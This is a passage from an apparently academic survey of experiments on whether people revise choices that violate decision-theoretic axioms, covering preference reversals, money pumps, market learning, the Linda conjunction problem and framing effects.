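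Herweg and colleagues classified violations of an axiom by what the participant did in the end. They called a violation a mistake if she ended up accepting the axiom and obeying it, and intentional if she ended up declining the axiom and still breaking it. Of the 240 cases that fit one of these descriptions, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

Participants broke an axiom at the first attempt in about 380 cases, counting each person and axiom once. About 44% of these violations were intentional and 19% were mistakes. In the remaining 37%, the person either accepted the axiom but kept breaking it, or declined the axiom but obeyed it anyway.

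The two experiments are easier to compare if we count only the violations that people clearly resolved, and look at how often they did so by rejecting the axiom instead of changing their choices. The first column below is calculated from Nielsen and Rehbeck's percentages.

| Share who rejected the axiom | Nielsen and Rehbeck | Herweg and colleagues, everyone | Herweg and colleagues, only those who accepted the axiom at first |
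|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 42% | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 7% | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 0% | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 0% | 91% | 63% |

Part of the disagreement is only about what counts as consistency. In Ohio, people were inconsistent if they chose differently when the same pair of gambles came up again. In Bonn, the axiom required people to treat two gambles alike if they offered the same prizes with the same probabilities, even if the prizes fell on different tickets. Savage's argument needed this premise when Hagen rearranged the tickets. People can reject the premise because of regret, but choosing differently between the same two gambles is much harder to defend.

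Another part comes from which participants were counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had accepted an axiom and then broken it. Humphrey and Kruse (2025) objected that this leaves out important evidence, and Herweg and colleagues agree. A person who declines an axiom, breaks it and changes nothing when shown the result looks like the clearest case of an intentional violation. When Herweg and colleagues excluded people who had declined an axiom, the share of intentional violations fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom.

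Which group to count depends on the question. To find out how many people accept an axiom, we have to include those who declined it. But if the question is whether people repair conflicts between their choices and their own rules, Nielsen and Rehbeck are right to exclude them, because they had no such conflict to repair. The last column of the table is then the fairer comparison.

Declining an axiom is also weak evidence of rejecting it. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that someone who agrees with a rule, and expects to follow it anyway, has no strong reason to let it choose for her and may prefer to make her own decisions. In about 70% of the cases that Herweg and colleagues call intentional, the person had declined the axiom from the beginning. If she then changed nothing in the last stage, perhaps because she was tired, she would count as an intentional violator without having considered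 the conflict. Herweg and colleagues reply that people in the intentional group changed their minds about an axiom more often than those in the mistake group, 29% of the time against 3%. This shows that some of them were paying attention, but not whether the other 71% were.

Even among people who had accepted the axioms, the Bonn participants were far more willing to reject transitivity and branch independence than those in Ohio. The display doesn't seem to be the reason, since the intentional share with the plain list of prizes was 83% for transitivity and 87% for branch independence, close to the figures with the ticket ranges. The display affected how often people broke some of the axioms, but not what they did about it afterwards. Other possible reasons are the gambles themselves, the missing reversed rules, and the chance to review all the relevant choices together, but nobody has yet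 varied these one at a time. The Ohio figures for branch independence also come from only 22 violations on a single problem.

### Conflicts that people leave alone

When Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants were shown that they had broken a rule they said they wanted to follow, more than a third of the time they changed nothing. They had six of these conflicts to review on average, and one person had 22, so some may have lost patience. They left 31% of conflicts standing at their first opportunity to revise for a given rule and 40% at their last, a difference that could be due to chance. The increase was clearer in another version of the experiment, which charged participants $1 to make their own choice instead of having it determined by the rule. Participants in that version accepted more rules, so they had more conflicts to review, and the share they left alone rose from 33% at the first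 opportunity to 65% at the last.

Lack of understanding also seems to matter. In the online experiment on independence, people who answered more comprehension questions correctly were less likely to leave a conflict unresolved. But a person can also understand a conflict and see no need to settle it. Nielsen and Rehbeck cite an argument by Gilboa and two colleagues that someone may accept a rule in general, make an exception in a particular case, and keep both.

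The same experiment included a test of cognitive reflection, made up of questions with a tempting wrong answer. People with above-average scores sided with independence less often than people with below-average scores. Among the high scorers, 27% changed their choices to fit the axiom and 30% dropped it, compared with 36% and 17% of the low scorers. If breaking independence were an error that careful thought reveals, the high scorers should have sided with the axiom more often.

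People who changed their choices also decided faster, first clicking after 28 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that a quick answer may reflect a strong preference for the axiom. It could equally reflect deference, since going along with a rule takes less thought than deciding it is wrong.

By contrast, one participant said the choices that had broken the rule were the ones that "troubled me most to choose", and changed all of them to follow it. Someone in this position may have been unsure which gamble they wanted and used the rule to decide, rather than holding a preference that conflicted with it.

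## Do practice and losing money make choices consistent?

People in these experiments lost little or nothing by leaving their conflicts unresolved. Other experimenters used money pumps to make participants lose money for being inconsistent, or let them practise many times with the same kinds of gamble. Most studied preference reversal, in which a person chooses one gamble over another but puts a higher price on the one they rejected.

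### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, describes a pair of gambles that several of these experiments used.

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer gamble | 35 in 36 | $4 | Lose $1 |
| Long shot | 11 in 36 | $16 | Lose $1.50 |

The two gambles pay almost the same on average, $3.86 and $3.85. Suppose a woman would rather play the safer gamble but says it is worth $3.50 to her and the long shot $6. An experimenter who holds her to these answers can sell her the long shot for $6, swap it for the safer gamble, and buy that back for $3.50. She then has no gamble and $2.50 less than she started with.

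The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic predicted this pattern before they observed it. In one experiment in their *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), people named selling prices for imaginary gambles and also chose between them. In 42.5% of all choices, they chose the safer gamble but priced the long shot higher. They did the opposite in only 3.1%. Careless slips would probably have produced a more even split. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the risk, but not far enough. This inflates the price of the long shot much more than that of the safer gamble. People choosing between the two gambles have no such starting point.

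Familiarity with gambling doesn't seem to prevent the reversal, because Lichtenstein and Slovic found it again among casino patrons in Las Vegas who were betting their own money. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then designed experiments to discredit the finding but found the reversal too, as they reported in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). In Braga's tabulation, the usual reversal made up 29.0% of choices when participants earned a fixed fee and 26.4% when they played for real money.

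The woman's answers violate transitivity if they all express preferences. She values the long shot the same as $6, prefers $6 to $3.50, and values $3.50 the same as the safer gamble, so she should prefer the long shot. But she may instead be violating procedure invariance, the principle that a person's ranking should not depend on whether she chooses or names a price. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden looked for reversals in choices alone. In 13.9% of cases, people's three choices formed the cycle that corresponds to the usual reversal, and in 2.9% they formed the opposite cycle. So some people seem to have cyclic preferences, perhaps because of regret. But Braga concludes that these play only a minor role, and that the switch between choosing and pricing is the more likely cause of most reversals.

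She may also be unwilling to buy a gamble at the price she gave for it, an excuse Ellsberg would have recognised. Experimenters usually ask for the lowest price at which a person would sell. If she would sell the long shot for $6 but pay only $3 for it, no one can start the money pump by selling it to her for $6.

### Running the pump on people

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien (1985) were among the first to carry out the trades. As Braga describes the experiment, each participant chose between the gambles in six pairs and priced all twelve, then did it all again. For one group, the experimenters made the three trades with real money on every reversal from the first round. They had told these participants that any transaction consistent with their answers might be made, but had not warned them about the pump. They also repeated the experiment with a different way of asking for prices,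 to deal with the gap between buying and selling prices, and the results were much the same.

| | Reversals per person, first round | Second round | Average gap between the two prices, first round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trades | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| Trades | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |

Braga concludes from this that people become less inconsistent after a money pump has exploited them, but the evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The group that lost money began with more reversals than the other group and ended with about as many, so part of its improvement may be a return to normal after an unusually inconsistent first round. Even after losing money, people still reversed on more than a quarter of the pairs. Both rounds used the same gambles, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would also be more consistent with new ones. The gap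 between prices narrowed in both groups, which suggests that people were adjusting their prices with or without the trades.

Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu (1990) made the lesson more obvious. Each of their 83 participants saw one pair of gambles at a time, said which she preferred, and gave a fair price for each. If her answers conflicted, she went through the trades immediately, then answered again about the same pair until her answers agreed. Then she moved on to the next pair.

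| Pair | People who reversed at first | Share of 83 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 29 | 35% |
| Second | 16 | 19% |
| Third | 7 | 8% |

The 29 people who reversed on the first pair went through an average of 1.7 rounds of trades before they stopped. Only five of them reversed on the second pair and none on the third. Of the seven people who reversed on the third pair, six had never been through the pump. So the lesson carried over to new gambles, at least within a session.

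It is less clear what participants learned. Nobody in this experiment played a gamble, so the only way to lose money was to give inconsistent answers. Participants could avoid that by putting the higher price on whichever gamble they had just said they preferred, without thinking about what either was worth. Braga similarly notes that their preferences between the gambles were irrelevant to how they did. They had learned to give matching answers to someone who would exploit a mismatch. Braga also notes that consumers outside a laboratory seldom meet anyone who exposes their inconsistencies so plainly.

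In *Rationality spillovers*, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) tested whether people would stay consistent where nobody was exploiting them. They exposed participants to market-like discipline in one setting and measured their consistency in another, where they valued gambles outside any market. The participants became more consistent there too, even when the choices were hypothetical and the gambles were over environmental goods. Something more general than the fear of losing money on the next trade must have changed, though it could have been a habit of checking their prices against their choices.

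### Changing a price or changing a preference

The woman with the two gambles can stop her losses in several ways. She can keep choosing the safer gamble and either cut her price for the long shot to below $3.50 or raise her price for the safer gamble above $6. She can also decide that she prefers the long shot and choose it instead.

Cherry and colleagues observed that people stopped reversing their preferences by lowering the values they stated. In an experiment Harold Lindman published in 1971, prices had also moved closer to choices by the sixth repetition. We would expect this if Lichtenstein and Slovic are right that the error was in the price of the long shot. In that case, people had coherent preferences but were bad at expressing them in dollars, and losing money corrected the prices they stated.

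But the money pump works by selling her the long shot at the price she named, so naming a lower price is an obvious defence even if she has no idea what the gamble is worth to her. The fall in stated values therefore doesn't show that her original choice was the sound one.

In ordinary preference reversal experiments, without a money pump, people have hardly any financial reason to make their answers consistent. Glenn Harrison calculated that inconsistent answers cost participants in his replication of Grether and Plott about 0.6 cents per decision. Braga thinks this understates the cost, because Harrison assumed that people misprice only when they reverse, and then by the smallest amount that could explain the reversal. The true cost might be several times higher and still be too small for anyone to notice.

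### Practice in auctions

People might learn consistency in markets even without a money pump, because they trade repeatedly and see the results. James Cox and David Grether tested this in *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996). In one version, five people each named a price at which they would sell a gamble. The person who named the lowest price sold it at the second-lowest price, and the other four played it. They did this five times in a row for each of two gambles, then chose between the gambles. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Braga gives for participants who played for real money.

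| | Reversed on first price | Reversed on fifth price |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer gamble (36 choices) | 27 | 10 |
| Chose the long shot (24 choices) | 2 | 8 |

Reversals fell from 29 to 18 and no longer went mainly in one direction. Repetition helped less in a group that faced random offers instead of an auction. By the fifth price, 40% of those who chose the safer gamble still priced the long shot higher, while nobody who chose the long shot priced the safer gamble higher. Cox and Grether credit the market with part of the improvement. Braga suggests a simpler reason, that people in the auctions had more experience of losing on the long shot. Four out of five people in each auction kept their gamble and played it, more than one would expect with random offers.

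That suggestion led to a later experiment by Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, which compared two ways repeated auctions could change people's bids. It found little sign that people moved their bids towards earlier market prices, but strong evidence that people bid less after a bad result. Because a long shot usually loses, people bid less for it over time and its price falls. At some point the price matches people's choices, and the usual reversal disappears.

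But the price can keep moving past the consistent range. With continued market exposure, Braga and colleagues found the opposite reversal, in which people choose the long shot but price the safer gamble higher. They conclude that market experience shapes behaviour but does not generally make it more consistent with standard theory. Cox and Grether's table may show the start of the same process, since opposite reversals rose from 2 cases to 8, although these numbers are small. An experimenter who stopped after five auctions could easily conclude that the price had settled in the consistent range when it was still moving.

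People with financial experience from outside the laboratory chose more consistently when real money was at stake. Peter Bohm (1994) offered finance students and bank employees a choice between 1,000 Swedish kronor after three months and 1,200 after fifteen months. When the payments were hypothetical, between 62% and 81% of those who chose the earlier payment put a higher price on the later one. Among 32 finance students who bid real money, only 15% of those who chose the earlier payment did this, and 18% of those who chose the later payment put a higher price on the earlier one. Financial training alone was therefore not enough to make choices consistent. Real payments may have been enough without the training, but Bohm did not test untrained people.

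### Repeating the Allais choices

Preference reversal involves two different kinds of question, so practice could remove it just by teaching people how to answer the harder one. In the Allais paradox, by contrast, both questions are choices. In *Learning in the Allais Paradox* (2006), van de Kuilen and Wakker gave people repeated practice with a simple version of it. For example, someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. Dividing both probabilities in the first pair by four gives the second pair, so by the independence axiom they should choose the $30 option in both pairs or the $40 option in both.

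Fifty-two people faced fifteen such problems, each made up of two choices. Half saw how their gambles turned out as they went along, while the others could learn only by thinking. Van de Kuilen and Wakker conclude that choices converge to expected utility when people can learn from both thought and experience, and less so when they can learn only from thought. *Data Van de Kuilen & Wakker (2006)* lists everyone's choices, and counting them gives the following shares of problems in which the two choices conflicted.

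| | First five problems | Last five problems |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 47% | 28% |
| Without feedback | 63% | 67% |

Someone choosing at random would be inconsistent half the time. By the end, people with feedback were clearly more consistent than that, and people without it were less consistent, so many of those without feedback were violating independence systematically. Two of them took the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second in all fifteen problems. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only 26 people and the feedback group was more consistent from the start. But thinking about similar problems over and over evidently didn't lead most people to notice a conflict and remove it.

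People with feedback also ended up with different attitudes to risk. On the first problem, 7 took the riskier option both times and 7 took the safer option both times. On the last problem, those numbers were 13 and 7, and 6 people were still inconsistent. Nobody had told the participants about independence, and there was no penalty for violating it. They may have become consistent without noticing that their earlier choices conflicted.

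Other work supports the role of feedback, with one exception. *Subjective probability weighting and the discovered preference hypothesis* (2009) reports an experiment with 62 people that measured how much weight they gave to each probability. In expected utility theory, a 10% chance counts for exactly 10%. People's weights moved significantly towards this rule when they saw the result after each choice, but not when they got no immediate results. The exception is *The impact of statistical learning on violations of the sure-thing principle*, in which people learned about unknown probabilities by observing data, as one might learn about Ellsberg's urn by drawing from it many times. They violated Savage's theory as often after learning the odds as before.

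### Do people discover their preferences or make them up?

Plott (1996) proposed the discovered preference hypothesis to explain these results together. It holds that people have stable preferences but may not act on them in an unfamiliar situation. In the first of three stages, their behaviour is erratic or even systematically irrational. With practice and feedback, they learn what their actions lead to and choose more consistently. Finally, they learn to anticipate how rational other people will be. On this account, preference reversals are mistakes that come from inexperience, and the consistent choices people make later reflect their real preferences.

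According to *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals*, stable preferences with random errors cannot explain people's answers about purely hypothetical gambles, but can explain their answers once they play the gambles out, even if they aren't paid for winning. The article's explanation is that participants start to keep score. If so, playing gives them a new goal, and they become consistent because they are pursuing it, which isn't quite the same as finding out what they wanted.

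*Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, found that each person's valuations were consistent with one another but started from an arbitrary level. Students were asked whether they would buy products such as wine and a cordless keyboard for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with higher digits offered more, but nearly all of them offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for the better of two wines. In another experiment, people named the payment they would need to listen to an unpleasant noise. Everyone asked for more when the noise was longer, but those who had first considered a higher payment asked for more than the others, and repetition did not close the gap.

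Both accounts predict that people will become consistent, so a fall in reversals doesn't show which is right. An experimenter could separate them by giving two randomly chosen groups different starting prices for the same gambles, then putting both through Chu and Chu's trades until each person's prices and choices agreed. The two groups should end with similar prices and choices if people discover preferences they already had, but should still differ if people build preferences around the first number they see. The noise experiment is close to the first half of this test, and its result favours Ariely and colleagues' account.

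Differences in luck offer another test of Plott's hypothesis. Suppose two people have the same tastes, but one wins on her first few long shots and the other loses. Under Plott's hypothesis, their bids could differ for a while but should converge with enough practice. Braga and colleagues found a strong reaction to bad results, which suggests that early luck could matter for some time. The participants with feedback who settled on opposite attitudes to risk could have had different tastes or different luck, and we can't tell which from their choices alone.

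Plott's hypothesis also implies that once people have found their preferences, further practice should change little. A new anomaly that appears after longer exposure is the hardest result for it to explain. Plott could reply that bidding against other people in an auction takes time to learn, and that the participants had not reached the third stage. That is possible, but if every inconsistency is treated as a sign that someone needs more practice, no experiment could count against the hypothesis.

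The two accounts may each be right about different kinds of choices. Someone who buys coffee every day has had many chances to learn how much she likes it, but few to learn what a 30% chance of $16 is worth to her. The gamble may have no set value for her to discover until she settles on one, and the money she loses along the way may determine what she settles on.

### When competition removes the threat

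There is evidence that ordinary market experience makes people's choices more consistent, even when nobody exploits them. List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, found considerable evidence that market experience makes people more rational. Such findings are hard to interpret when people choose how much to trade, because people who were already consistent may trade more. List (2011), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, addressed this with a field experiment that gave people market experience they had not sought out. That experience alone was enough to eliminate the gap between the most people would pay for a good and the least they would accept to sell it.

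But competition can also protect people who stay inconsistent. Imagine a woman with a voucher for a cup of coffee on Friday. On Monday she decides she would rather have tea on Friday, and on Tuesday she wants coffee again. If only one person trades vouchers, he can charge her $1 for each swap, and by Wednesday she will have her coffee voucher back and $2 less. If many people trade vouchers, and swapping costs them nothing, they will undercut each other until the fee falls to zero, so she won't lose money by changing her mind.

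Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a general result of this kind. In a competitive equilibrium, where no trader can set prices and supply matches demand, no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she began with. They call such a series a Dutch book, though it is closer to what others call a money pump. The result holds for any beliefs consumers have about their own future behaviour, including false ones, and for any time-separable preferences. Time-separable means roughly that how much someone values what she consumes in one period doesn't depend on what she consumes in another. The result covers plans that conflict from one day to the next, but it doesn't obviously cover the tea drinker, whose three preferences conflict all at once.

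The protection depends on low trading costs and on competition, since a monopolist could still exploit the same people. In an earlier version of the work, Yariv and Laibson (2004) add transaction costs and find that money-losing trades then become plausible, but only for people who are wrong about what they will do later. If each voucher swap costs 20 cents to process, competition can't bring the fee below that. A woman who knows on Monday that she will want coffee again on Tuesday can save 40 cents by not swapping, while one who expects to keep wanting tea will pay for both swaps.

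Participants in the experiments by Berg and colleagues and by Chu and Chu faced a single trader who knew all their answers and had no rivals. If most real markets are closer to the competitive ones Laibson and Yariv describe, the pressure that made people consistent in these experiments may be rare outside them, and an inconsistent person could trade for years without a loss that would alert her to the problem.

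The absence of money pumps therefore doesn't show that people's preferences are coherent, as Laibson and Yariv themselves point out. Consumers with unusual preferences still end up with different things from consumers with standard preferences. For example, someone who resolves every month to start saving the next month, but never does, may reach retirement with no savings. She paid a fair price for everything she bought, so no trader exploited her, and she never had a series of losing trades that gave her a reason to examine her plans.

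## Do people repair conflicts in probability and moral judgements?

Someone who violates independence can reply, as Allais did, that she doesn't accept the axiom. The rules of probability are harder to reject, so they offer a cleaner test of whether people correct a conflict once they see it. One of the simplest is the conjunction rule, under which two things can't be more likely to be true together than either is alone.

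### The Linda problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested this rule with a description of a fictional woman, Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable, including that she is a bank teller and that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement.

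Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so Linda can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. Yet 89% of 88 students with no training in statistics ranked "feminist bank teller" as more probable, as did 85% of 32 doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses in statistics. Tversky and Kahneman had expected even the untrained students to notice that one statement included the other and rank them correctly. They concluded that people had ranked the statements by how well each one fitted Linda, who sounds more like a feminist than a bank teller.

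Such beliefs are open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 30% chance that Linda is a bank teller and a 50% chance that she is a feminist bank teller. She will pay $5 for a ticket that pays $10 if Linda is a feminist bank teller. She will also sell, for $3, a ticket that pays $10 if Linda is a bank teller, feminist or not. After both trades she is $2 down. If Linda is a feminist bank teller, the woman wins $10 and owes $10 to the buyer of the other ticket. If Linda isn't a bank teller, neither ticket pays. If Linda is a bank teller but not a feminist, the woman owes another $10.

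Tversky and Kahneman then tried to make the conflict harder to miss. Each row below describes a separate group.

| Task | People | Share who favoured the longer statement |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable of the two statements | 142 | 85% |
| Rate the probability of each on a nine-point scale | 119 | 82% |
| Choose the more convincing of two arguments | 58 | 65% |
| Rate each, with the shorter one reworded to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 | 57% |
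| Choose which statement to bet on for an imaginary $10 | 60 | 56% |
| Rate each (graduate students with several statistics courses) | 64 | 36% |

The people who chose between arguments read one that explained the rule: every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but some bank tellers are not feminists. The other argument was that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. Most people found the argument about resemblance more convincing, so reading the correct reasoning was not enough to make them accept it.

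One explanation is that people take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. On that reading, neither statement includes the other, so there is no conflict. The "whether or not" wording was meant to rule out that reading. It probably did for some people, but more than half still rated the longer statement higher.

Another experiment avoids the ambiguity. Students could bet on 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. They could choose the sequence red-green-red-red-red or the same sequence with an extra green at the start, and would win $25 if their sequence came up. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it can never win when the shorter one loses. Of 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, apparently because it has more greens, which come up more often than reds. But when 88 other students were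 asked which argument about the two sequences was correct, 76% chose the valid one. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that gambling makes people think about when each bet would pay, which makes the valid argument easier to appreciate.

Small changes to a question can greatly reduce errors in probability judgements. In one problem, students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65% of students made it higher. The error rate fell to 31% when they first estimated how many of the men were over 55, to 25% when the question asked about a sample of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% with both changes. The students given the easier questions had no more training than the others. Evidently, many people who break the rule know how to follow it.

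### When people see their own error

In most of these experiments nobody told the participants that they had made a mistake, but Tversky and Kahneman told 24 doctors, mostly hospital residents. In an earlier experiment, other doctors had judged which symptoms a patient with a blood clot in the lung was likely to have. They typically thought her more likely to have both shortness of breath and partial paralysis than to have partial paralysis, because only shortness of breath is typical of the condition. Across five problems of this kind, they broke the conjunction rule 91% of the time.

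The 24 doctors answered the same questionnaire and then discussed their errors as a group. They did not defend their answers, though some mentioned "the nature of clinical experience", and most seemed surprised and dismayed. Allais responded very differently to the independence axiom. Students without statistical training were less troubled than the doctors, but most did not defend their answers either. One accepted the rule and explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

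Tversky and Kahneman call a judgement a fallacy only if most people who make it would agree, after a suitable explanation, that they had made a real error and should have known better. This is close to the definition of a mistake used for the axioms of choice, and the doctors' reaction suggests that their errors meet it. But the evidence is informal, and Tversky and Kahneman do not report how many doctors accepted the correction or whether they avoided the error afterwards. A doctor might also have found it hard to defend an elementary error in front of colleagues.

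People can accept the rule and still not know which probabilities to adopt. One group of students estimated how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" appear in four pages of a novel, and another estimated how many have "n" as their sixth letter. The typical answers were 13.4 and 4.7, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. Someone who held both beliefs could resolve the conflict by dividing the first number by three, tripling the second, or changing both. If she also thought only half of the words with "n" in that position end in "ing", she would need a sixfold correction.

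The statistician Dennis Lindley once told Tversky and Kahneman that "inside every incoherent person there is a coherent one trying to get out". They disagreed with him because they didn't think people had an underlying coherent set of beliefs to recover. The doctors may have wanted to be consistent, but they would still have had to work out a new probability for partial paralysis.

### Money and discussion

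In *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) gave the two statements about Linda to 361 students in California. Some answered alone. Others could first discuss the problem in pairs or groups of three, but each person still gave their own answer. Some received $4 for a correct answer, and the rest $2 for any answer. The table shows how many people chose the longer statement.

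| | $2 for any answer | $4 for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58% of 86 | 33% of 94 |
| In pairs | 48% of 56 | 13% of 38 |
| In threes | 26% of 39 | 10% of 48 |

Even the highest of these error rates is well below the 85% that Tversky and Kahneman found. The wording also matters. When Charness and colleagues left "single" out of the description, 36% of people who answered alone without the reward made the error.

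Charness and colleagues think the reward made people try harder. But they also told the people who could earn it that there was a correct answer. Someone who had taken the question as a request for her impression of Linda, like the student who thought he was giving his opinion, would have reason to reread it as a problem in logic. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the information.

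Discussion helped less than it would have if anyone who saw the answer could always convince the others. In that case, a pair would go wrong only when both members would have gone wrong alone. With an individual error rate of 58%, 34% of pairs would go wrong, but 48% did. For groups of three, the predicted rate is 20% and the actual rate was 26%. So some people apparently heard the correct answer from a partner and kept their own.

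Others may have accepted the correct answer without understanding it. Three of the 29 three-person groups had one member who was right and two who were wrong, but none had two who were right and one who was wrong. Charness and colleagues suggest that when two members agree on the correct answer, the third may go along without being persuaded. If so, the low error rate in these groups overstates how many people saw the conflict for themselves.

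They conclude that the conjunction fallacy has little importance for economics, because people usually discuss important decisions and have something at stake. This doesn't follow when nobody has compared the conflicting judgements. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, about the following year. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations at 0.14% on average. Another group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations at 0.47%. An analyst who discussed the invasion scenario with a colleague would not have corrected this error unless one of them thought to ask about the suspension alone.

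### Does understanding a rule lead people to accept it?

In their 1974 experiment on Allais's gambles, Slovic and Tversky proposed that the better people understand a valid principle, the more readily they will accept it. This understanding/acceptance principle, as it is now called, offers a way to judge disputed rules by experiment. If people move towards a rule as they come to understand it, their earlier violations were probably mistakes, but if they understand it and don't move towards it, the rule may be wrong for the problem.

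Stanovich and West (1999), in *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making*, tested this principle by checking whether more reflective and more able people gave the standard answers more often, and by giving people arguments about the answers to see which way people changed theirs.

One of their problems concerns a taxi in a hit-and-run accident in a city where 85% of taxis are green and 15% are blue. A witness says that the taxi was blue, and tests show that she identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. People have to estimate the probability that the taxi was blue. Of every 100 taxis, she would correctly call 12 of the 15 blue ones blue and wrongly call 17 of the 85 green ones blue. So when she reports a blue taxi, she is right 12 times out of 29, or about 41% of the time. Many people answer 80%, which doesn't account for how rare blue taxis are.

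After reading an explanation of the standard answer, people showed no strong tendency to move towards it, either in this problem or in a similar one about a medical test. People who relied mainly on the witness also scored higher on cognitive ability than those who gave an answer near 41%. According to the understanding/acceptance principle, both results count against the standard answer. Some philosophers think the city-wide figures may be irrelevant, for instance because they don't show which taxis were near the accident. But the calculation is also harder to follow than the one about Linda, so people may have read the explanation without understanding it, like B in Gilboa's example.

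The results for the Linda problem fit the principle better, because people with statistical training made fewer errors when the two statements were easy to compare. However, a statistics course also teaches students which answer their teachers expect. Someone who gives that answer, or who changes her mind after reading an argument that sounds like a textbook, may be deferring to experts. Presenting arguments on both sides reduces this problem but doesn't remove it if participants can guess which side the experimenter believes.

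Another difficulty is that experts who fully understand a principle can disagree about it, as Savage and Allais did. In *The understanding/acceptance principle*, Hardman (2001) doubts that the principle named in the title can help us choose between competing theories of rationality, and finds little evidence that anyone has applied it successfully. It seems more useful for finding out what people accept than for proving what they ought to accept.

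### Two descriptions of the same choice

Conflicts also arise when a person judges the same thing differently under two descriptions. This violates description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same judgement. In the best-known example, a disease is expected to kill 600 people and there are two programmes to fight it.

| | Certain programme | Risky programme |
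|---|---|---|
| Described by lives saved | 200 people will be saved | One-third chance that all 600 are saved, two-thirds chance that nobody is |
| Described by deaths | 400 people will die | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 do |

People choose the certain programme more often when they read about lives saved than when they read about deaths. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1984 that people confronted with their conflicting answers were puzzled, and wanted to keep both answers but also to be consistent. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, point out that Kahneman and Tversky gave no figures for this, and cite a study by Deborah Frisch (1993) that does. Among people who had answered the two versions differently, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another said the versions should be treated the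 same. The others did not think they had made an error.

McKenzie and colleagues also describe three of their own experiments, which they have not yet published in full. In one, people read both versions of a slightly modified disease problem. Of these, 71% chose the certain programme when the problem described lives saved and 55% when it described deaths, and about 20% switched programmes between versions. The researchers then put the versions side by side, explained that only the wording differed, and asked people to rate from −3 to 3 how reasonable it was to answer them differently. The average rating was 1.3 among people who had switched and 0.1 among the rest. Arguments for and against description invariance had almost no effect on these ratings. The results cover only the 53% of participants who passed a fairly difficult test of whether they understood the arguments, so confusion is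 a less likely explanation here than in the taxi problem.

In another of these experiments, people rated how lean or fatty some ground beef was when the researchers described it as "85% lean", and again when they described it as "15% fat". The two ratings differed 45% of the time. When the researchers pointed out that only the description had changed, 15% of all participants revised a rating, mostly to make the two match. So at most a third of the people with conflicting ratings repaired them. After everyone had read arguments on both sides, only another 2% made a change.

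### What the wording tells people

McKenzie and colleagues argue that many people are right not to change their answers, because a speaker's choice of words can carry information. In an experiment by two of the researchers, people poured water from a full cup into an empty one until each was half full. When then told to place a "half-empty" cup at the edge of the table, they more often chose the cup that had been full. Similarly, a seller may mention the fat in beef because the beef is fattier than most, so it is sensible for a shopper with no other information to rate "15% fat" as fattier than "85% lean".

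If wording matters because it suggests what is normal, it should matter less to people who already know what is normal. When people judged a basketball player who either "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60% of shots", those who knew a lot about basketball were much less affected by the wording. But the wording of a medical problem influenced them as much as anyone else, so they weren't just more careful readers.

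This explains people's first answers better than it explains their refusal to revise. A shopper who learns that both labels describe the same packet has no reason to rate it differently under each label. But if she imagines packets from two sellers, her ratings can reasonably differ, and she has no conflict to repair. Some participants may have pictured two sellers even after the researchers put the descriptions side by side.

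The explanation also works less well for the disease problem, where the wording describes both programmes in terms of lives saved or both in terms of deaths. It isn't clear why either wording would give someone information in favour of one programme. Here McKenzie and colleagues argue that if a person's preferences are incomplete, so that she can't rank the programmes, she makes no error by choosing the certain one on one occasion and the risky one on another.

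They acknowledge that two choices that are harmless on their own can still lose money together. Suppose a man takes $24 for certain over a 25% chance of $100. Separately, he takes a 75% chance of losing $100 over a certain loss of $75. Together, his choices give him a 25% chance of gaining $24 and a 75% chance of losing $76. The two options he turned down would have given him a 25% chance of gaining $25 and a 75% chance of losing $75, which is a dollar better in either case. He therefore has a reason to revise his choices, even if he found each pair of options hard to rank.

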